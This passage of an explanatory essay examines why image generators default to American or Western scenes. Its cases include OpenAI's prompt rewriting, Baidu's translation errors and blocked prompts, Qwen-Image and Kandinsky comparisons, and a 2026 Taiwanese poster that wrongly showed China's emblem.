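| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

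GPT-4o's images were more varied overall, but the share of people who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian fell from 7% to 4%. OpenAI had said in 2022 that it aimed to reflect the world's population. If that was still its aim, the newer model fell far short, since more than half of the world's people live in Asia. The large increase in Black people in the images is what one would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on a bias that gets a lot of attention in the United States.

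The new mix doesn't match the United States either, where almost a fifth of people are Latino. Because GPT-4o's image generator was a new model, its training data could explain the change just as well as any instruction.

The main reply to the critics is that the defaults were skewed before anyone added an instruction. DALL-E 3's early images mostly showed White people, and leaving vague prompts alone would have kept that bias. DALL-E 3's 90% in the table suggests that the 2023 instructions didn't change much, if they were still in place when OpenAI ran this test. The critics' opponents therefore have a good argument against simply removing diversity instructions, but it isn't a reply to the GDELT Project's complaint that companies had fixed too little.

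### Why is rewriting such good evidence of developers' influence?

Researchers can change a prompt's wording while keeping the image model and its training data the same. If the images then change, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, the wording must be responsible. The effect of a filter or of preference tuning is much harder to isolate. Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to the same two image models, so their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than Alsudais's comparison, even though Alsudais covered far more countries.

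Prompt rewriting can change images in different directions. It made the Saudi kitchen more conspicuously Saudi and gave the potato kings a multi-ethnic crowd. The best evidence that it can also Americanise scenes is Urman and colleagues' finding that rewritten prompts with no country specified were most similar to those for the United States. That comparison used only text, so the language model may favour American scenes before the image model generates anything.

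That wouldn't necessarily make the American details a developer's choice. OpenAI put a language model between the user and the image model and wrote the instructions about diversity, but the company is unlikely to have told the language model to dress Saudi couples in traditional clothes. The language model probably learned that association from its training text, so a skew in data can enter the image through a step that the developer added.

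OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it wanted vague prompts to eventually produce images better suited to the user's location. A request for "a festival" from Lagos might produce a Nigerian festival instead of an American one. But if the rewriter treats Nigeria the way it treated Saudi Arabia, someone in Lagos who asks for a couple cooking dinner could get a clichéd image of Nigeria without having mentioned the country.

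## Do image generators built outside the United States behave differently?

Image generators built outside the United States don't consistently behave differently from American ones. Generators from China, Britain and Germany have shown much the same American or Western defaults, so a developer's nationality can't be the whole cause.

Several of the models in the studies above weren't American. Stable Diffusion comes from Stability AI, a British company, and FLUX comes from Black Forest Labs, a German one. Yet in the 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's default scenes looked more like home to Americans than to anyone else, and FLUX.1-dev drew the large suburban houses for Nigeria. Qwen-Image comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its defaults in *Exposing Blindspots* differed very little from those of the other open models.

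We learn more from this test if a Chinese company's model draws American scenes than if it draws Chinese ones. American scenes can't be explained by the company's nationality, but they might still result from its decisions, such as using English captions, a text encoder trained mostly on English, or prompts translated into English. If the model draws Chinese scenes, the reason could be Chinese data, the company's decisions, or both.

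### Baidu's patriotic cat

The best-known case involves Wenxin Yige, an image generator from the Chinese search company Baidu. In early February 2023, someone reportedly asked it for "a patriotic cat" and got a cat with an American flag behind it. The story comes from a technology commentator who writes as Boss Fei on the Chinese app WeChat, and *Countdown to ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023) translated it into English. Boss Fei blamed the training data, which had apparently led the model to treat patriotism as love for the United States.

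Baidu is unlikely to have wanted this result, since its chief executive, Robin Li, was promoting the company's ERNIE language model to investors as "a very localized LLM for the Chinese market". According to Boss Fei, Baidu responded by banning "patriotism", "patriotic cat" and related words from prompts. The ban hid the mistake, but the model would still have had the same association.

If the report is accurate, it is a rare example of a specifically American detail from a Chinese product. But Boss Fei was repeating a claim that had circulated online, and the account doesn't include how many times anyone tried the prompt, so the picture could be a fluke.

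This probably happened because English had entered the system somewhere. Pictures that English speakers label "patriotic" often show the American flag, while pictures with the equivalent Chinese label would presumably show the Chinese flag.

### Did Baidu translate prompts into English?

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023. Within a week, users were sharing pictures that seemed to confuse English words, although the prompts were in Chinese. *Chinese search giant Baidu defends AI research capabilities* (Feng, 2023) describes two of these errors, and *Baidu's AI Image Generation Is a Literal Meme Machine* (Li, 2023) collects several more. The technology news site TechNode reported that an influencer tested ERNIE Bot with *yi keyi douzi*, a meaningless Chinese phrase that translates word for word as "one can bean". ERNIE Bot drew a can of beans, although *keyi* means "can"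 only in the sense of being able to do something.

| What the Chinese prompt asked for | What ERNIE Bot drew | Does translation through English explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, the country | A turkey | Yes, the Chinese words are unrelated |
| A crane, the machine | A crane, the bird | Yes, the Chinese words are unrelated |
| A bus, the computer part | A bus, the vehicle | Yes, the Chinese words are different |
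| "One can bean" | A can of beans | Yes, the pun works only in English |
| A computer mouse | A mouse | Possibly, but the usual Chinese word also contains the character for "mouse" |
| "Lion's head", a dish of pork meatballs | A flaming lion's head | Not needed, since the Chinese name also mentions a lion |
| "Monkey year, horse month", an idiom for an unknown future date | A monkey, a horse and the moon | Probably not, because "month" and "moon" share a character in Chinese but not a word in English |

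The first four errors are good evidence that English was involved. The last two show that the model, or the software around it, also took Chinese phrases too literally, so translation doesn't explain all the errors.

On 22 March, the art influencer Liu Dake asked whether Baidu had translated users' prompts and sent them to a foreign generator such as Stable Diffusion. He also said that ERNIE Bot drew a white person when the user didn't specify a nationality. Baidu replied the next day that ERNIE Bot was "totally self-developed" and used the company's own image model, ERNIE-ViLG. It said it had trained the system on public data from the global internet.

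Baidu's reply, as given in these reports, didn't settle whether the product translated prompts, because a company can build its own image model and still translate prompts before they reach it. Baidu's researchers had tested their model with Chinese prompts for *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2023), so the model didn't need English ones, but the chatbot may have handled prompts differently.

Mistranslated training captions could also have caused some of the errors. Suppose Baidu's software had translated "turkey" in the English caption of a bird photograph as *Tu'erqi*, the Chinese name of the country. A model trained on that photograph and caption would learn to draw the bird when someone asked for the country, even if nobody translated the prompt. This explanation is plausible because an earlier version of the research paper, *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* (2022), cites LAION-400M, a large collection of pictures with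 English captions, though the citation doesn't prove that Baidu trained on it. It is a poor explanation for the can of beans, which would have required a very odd mistranslation in a caption.

Baidu corrected these errors quickly. Feng found that by noon on 23 March, ERNIE Bot no longer confused the two cranes or the two turkeys. Retraining a large model normally takes much longer, so Baidu probably changed how the product handled particular words. TechNode reported that a prompt for Turkey now produced a hot-air balloon and a young Turkish girl. The image depicted the right country, although hot-air balloons are a tourist cliché.

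The case therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a Chinese product can pick up English associations even when its users write in Chinese. No one has shown that Baidu used a foreign generator. Most of the errors aren't specifically American, since "crane" has the same two meanings in British English and a white person could come from many countries. Only the cat picture included an American flag, and it is the least well documented.

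### Which subjects did Baidu block?

Blocked prompts are much clearer evidence of a developer's influence. According to The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI*, early testers reported that ERNIE-ViLG wouldn't draw Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. Prompts that mentioned democracy or the Chinese flag could also fail. Users saw a message saying that their request broke the rules and they should change it.

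An error message like that can't come from the training data, so Baidu must have decided which subjects to refuse, presumably with Chinese censorship in mind. American companies also blocked prompts, but different ones. OpenAI blocked requests for pictures of Joe Biden or Angela Merkel in DALL-E 2, while Midjourney allowed both but blocked the word "Jinping", the given name of China's leader. All the Western services that The Decoder checked accepted "democracy" and "Tiananmen Square".

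The restriction on flags might help explain the cat. If Baidu had also removed pictures of the Chinese flag from its training data, the model would have had few Chinese examples of patriotism to learn from and could have relied on American ones instead. This is speculation. Baidu could refuse prompts without removing any training pictures, and nobody has reported that it removed them.

Blocking affects whether a user gets a picture, but not what an ordinary street or breakfast looks like in it, so a developer's country can affect its product a great deal without making everyday scenes look more local.

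### How do Chinese models compare with American ones?

If a developer's nationality mattered a lot, a Chinese model should be less biased towards the West than an American one. Malakouti and colleagues' study of 576 activities allows a rough check because it tested the Chinese model Qwen-Image, the British Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the German FLUX.1-dev and three American models.

Qwen-Image scored 0.60 for faithfulness on the Western countries and 0.55 on the Global South, a gap of 0.05. The other five models had gaps of 0.04 or 0.05, so the developer's country made no visible difference.

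Qwen-Image's score for exaggerated clichés was also higher for the Global South (0.10) than for the Western countries (0.06). This was the largest increase among the six models, although scores varied so much between countries that the difference from the other models may mean little. Having a Chinese developer evidently didn't prevent the model from stereotyping other non-Western countries.

The comparison is less suitable for testing whether Qwen-Image has an advantage with Chinese scenes, because the models generally did well on China, which often ranked near the United States and Germany. American companies' models seem to have learned a lot about China, or at least about the details on the researchers' lists. Two American language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote those lists, so an accurate local detail missing from the lists would have counted against an image. Local people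 marked 90% of the listed details as correct, which limits this problem, but the lists may still have left out some accurate details.

Because every prompt named a country, the comparison also can't reveal Qwen-Image's defaults.

Baidu's researchers ran an earlier comparison for *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0*. They prepared 300 prompts in matching Chinese and English versions and had people compare their model's pictures with those from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They named geography among the categories where their model did particularly well. But only 24 prompts were in that category, and half of the full set came from Baidu's own earlier work. Raters judged how well the pictures matched the prompt and how good they looked, so a picture could score well and still not convince a local person.

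### What did it take to make a model better at Russian subjects?

Russian developers faced a similar problem. *CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025) was written mainly by researchers at Sber AI, part of Russia's largest bank, which makes an image generator called Kandinsky. They first asked five models for images of well-known subjects from Russian and Soviet popular culture. Two of the models were Russian, YandexART from the search company Yandex and the older Kandinsky 2.2. The other three were DALL-E 3, Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

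The models, including the Russian ones, often failed to produce the requested character or object. They tended to produce something else with a few recognisable Russian elements. The researchers blame training data dominated by American and western European popular culture, although they didn't measure it.

To improve Kandinsky 3.1, they built a collection of Russian pictures:

1. They listed about 8,000 subjects in 17 categories, such as samovars, birch trees, stuffed buns called pirozhki and the Soviet VAZ-2101 car.
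2. They searched the web for each subject in Russian. Training on the raw results worked badly, so people removed blurred, distorted and irrelevant pictures by hand.
3. They tried captions from an AI model, but it made factual mistakes and missed names. It described a still from the cartoon *Orange Cow* as a pig in a simple, child-friendly style.
4. People wrote new captions of 2 to 10 sentences, and a second group checked them.

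Writing a caption took 4.52 minutes on average, less than it took to correct an AI-written one. At that rate, captioning the final collection of about 200,000 pictures would have taken roughly 15,000 hours. Training used 416 high-end graphics processors. Liu and colleagues improved Stable Diffusion's pictures of five countries with far less effort, using a couple of hundred images for each country. However, the larger project also aimed to teach the model thousands of specific things.

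The instructions for this collection also allowed stills from foreign films if they contained Russian or Soviet elements, so the model could have learned some of Hollywood's ideas about Russia.

Twelve people then compared the results on 120 prompts, choosing which picture matched the prompt better and which looked better. The tuned Kandinsky 3.1 clearly beat Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion XL and YandexART. The difference between it and DALL-E 3 was small enough that Vasilev and colleagues think it could change with different prompts.

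That last result suggests that where a model was built does not decide how well it depicts a country. DALL-E 3, an American model without this special training, did about as well on Russian subjects as a Russian model that had it, and clearly better than another Russian model. DALL-E 3 may have been a stronger model with more varied data, or its prompt rewriting may have supplied useful details.

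The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new pictures, because Kandinsky 3.1 is a newer model than 2.2 and would probably have done better anyway. The team would have had to score Kandinsky 3.1 before and after the extra training, but they show only example pictures for that comparison, including a painted wooden window and the cartoon character Cheburashka. The examples look like progress, but the developers chose them, so they may not be typical.

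### Cosmonauts with American flags

In the Russian study, people wrote the captions with Russian culture in mind, but the team translated them all into English for training. The Russian word for a cosmonaut often became "astronaut", and cosmonauts still appeared with American flags. Pirozhki, translated as "pies", had a similar problem.

It isn't quite clear where the flags came from. Vasilev and colleagues write that the flags appear in most of the dataset's photographs of cosmonauts, but translating a caption can't put a flag on a photograph. They also present the problem as an example of wrong output, so they may mean that the word "astronaut" led the model to draw the American astronauts it had already learned to draw. Either way, a Russian subject gained an American detail in a model built in Moscow.

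This makes the translation theory about Baidu more believable, because it shows that a developer can lose local meaning by translating into English even when it uses its own generator. *AltDiffusion*, the paper on the multilingual model of that name, gives a Chinese example. A translation program may turn the name of the painter Qi Baishi into "white stone", and the prompt that reaches the image model then no longer indicates that the user meant a person.

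Translation is a developer's choice, but the American flag probably comes from the data, since pictures of astronauts with English captions are likely to show American astronauts. To fix the cosmonaut pictures, a developer could keep the Russian word in the captions or add more pictures labelled "cosmonaut". As with the Finnish and Amharic prompts, the language a system uses can affect the picture as much as the country named in the request.

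### Why did an American tool draw a Chinese emblem?

The opposite happened in Taiwan in August 2026. According to FTV News' *Official AI-created infographic shows China emblem instead of Taiwan* (2026), an AI-generated poster about the consumer protection law used China's national emblem to represent Taiwan's central government. The poster was in the lift of a public housing block in Taichung. Taiwan has its own government, but China claims the island as its territory, so this was a serious mistake for a city office to make. One resident said it felt as if the Chinese Communist Party had infiltrated Taiwan.

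The Taichung social housing poster that showed China's national emblem was labeled as made with Google's Gemini, according to 游 (2026), in *糗爆！台中社宅文宣驚見中國國徽 市府道歉*, for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. The emblem, a red badge with gold stars, appeared beside a drawing of a government building and above the words "central/local", according to 顏 (2026), in *台中社宅驚見「中國國徽」宣導圖！台中市府認疏失 全面撤除挨轟失職*. *台中社宅文宣驚見中國國徽！林楚茵轟「國安破口」*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, also mentions Chinese police uniforms and errors about the law, which suggests that the emblem wasn't an isolated mistake.

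The city removed the posters and apologised. Its housing office said an employee had relied too much on the software and hadn't enlarged the picture to check the details. Opposition politicians asked whether China had taken over the city government, but carelessness is a far more likely explanation than sympathy for Beijing. 李 (2026) reported in *議員批公部門對AI使用缺乏完整管理與審核 中市數位局允訂《人工智慧作業指引》* that the city's digital chief promised on 17 August that there would be rules for the use of AI by the end of the year.

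The Chinese state symbols on the Taiwanese government notice more plausibly came from the training data than from a developer's choice, since an American company is unlikely to have wanted them there. Mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, so pictures of Chinese officials and emblems probably outnumber Taiwanese ones among images with Chinese captions. If the employee asked in Chinese for a symbol of "the central government", the model may have drawn the one most common in its training data. Similarly, Kazakh evaluators found Russian details in their images.

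But none of these reports includes the prompt. The employee may have written it in Chinese or English, mentioned Taiwan or left it out, or pasted in the text of the law and let Gemini design the whole poster. Each would point to a different weakness. Running the same request in traditional Chinese, simplified Chinese and English, with and without the word "Taiwan", would show whether the language or the missing country name caused the emblem to appear.
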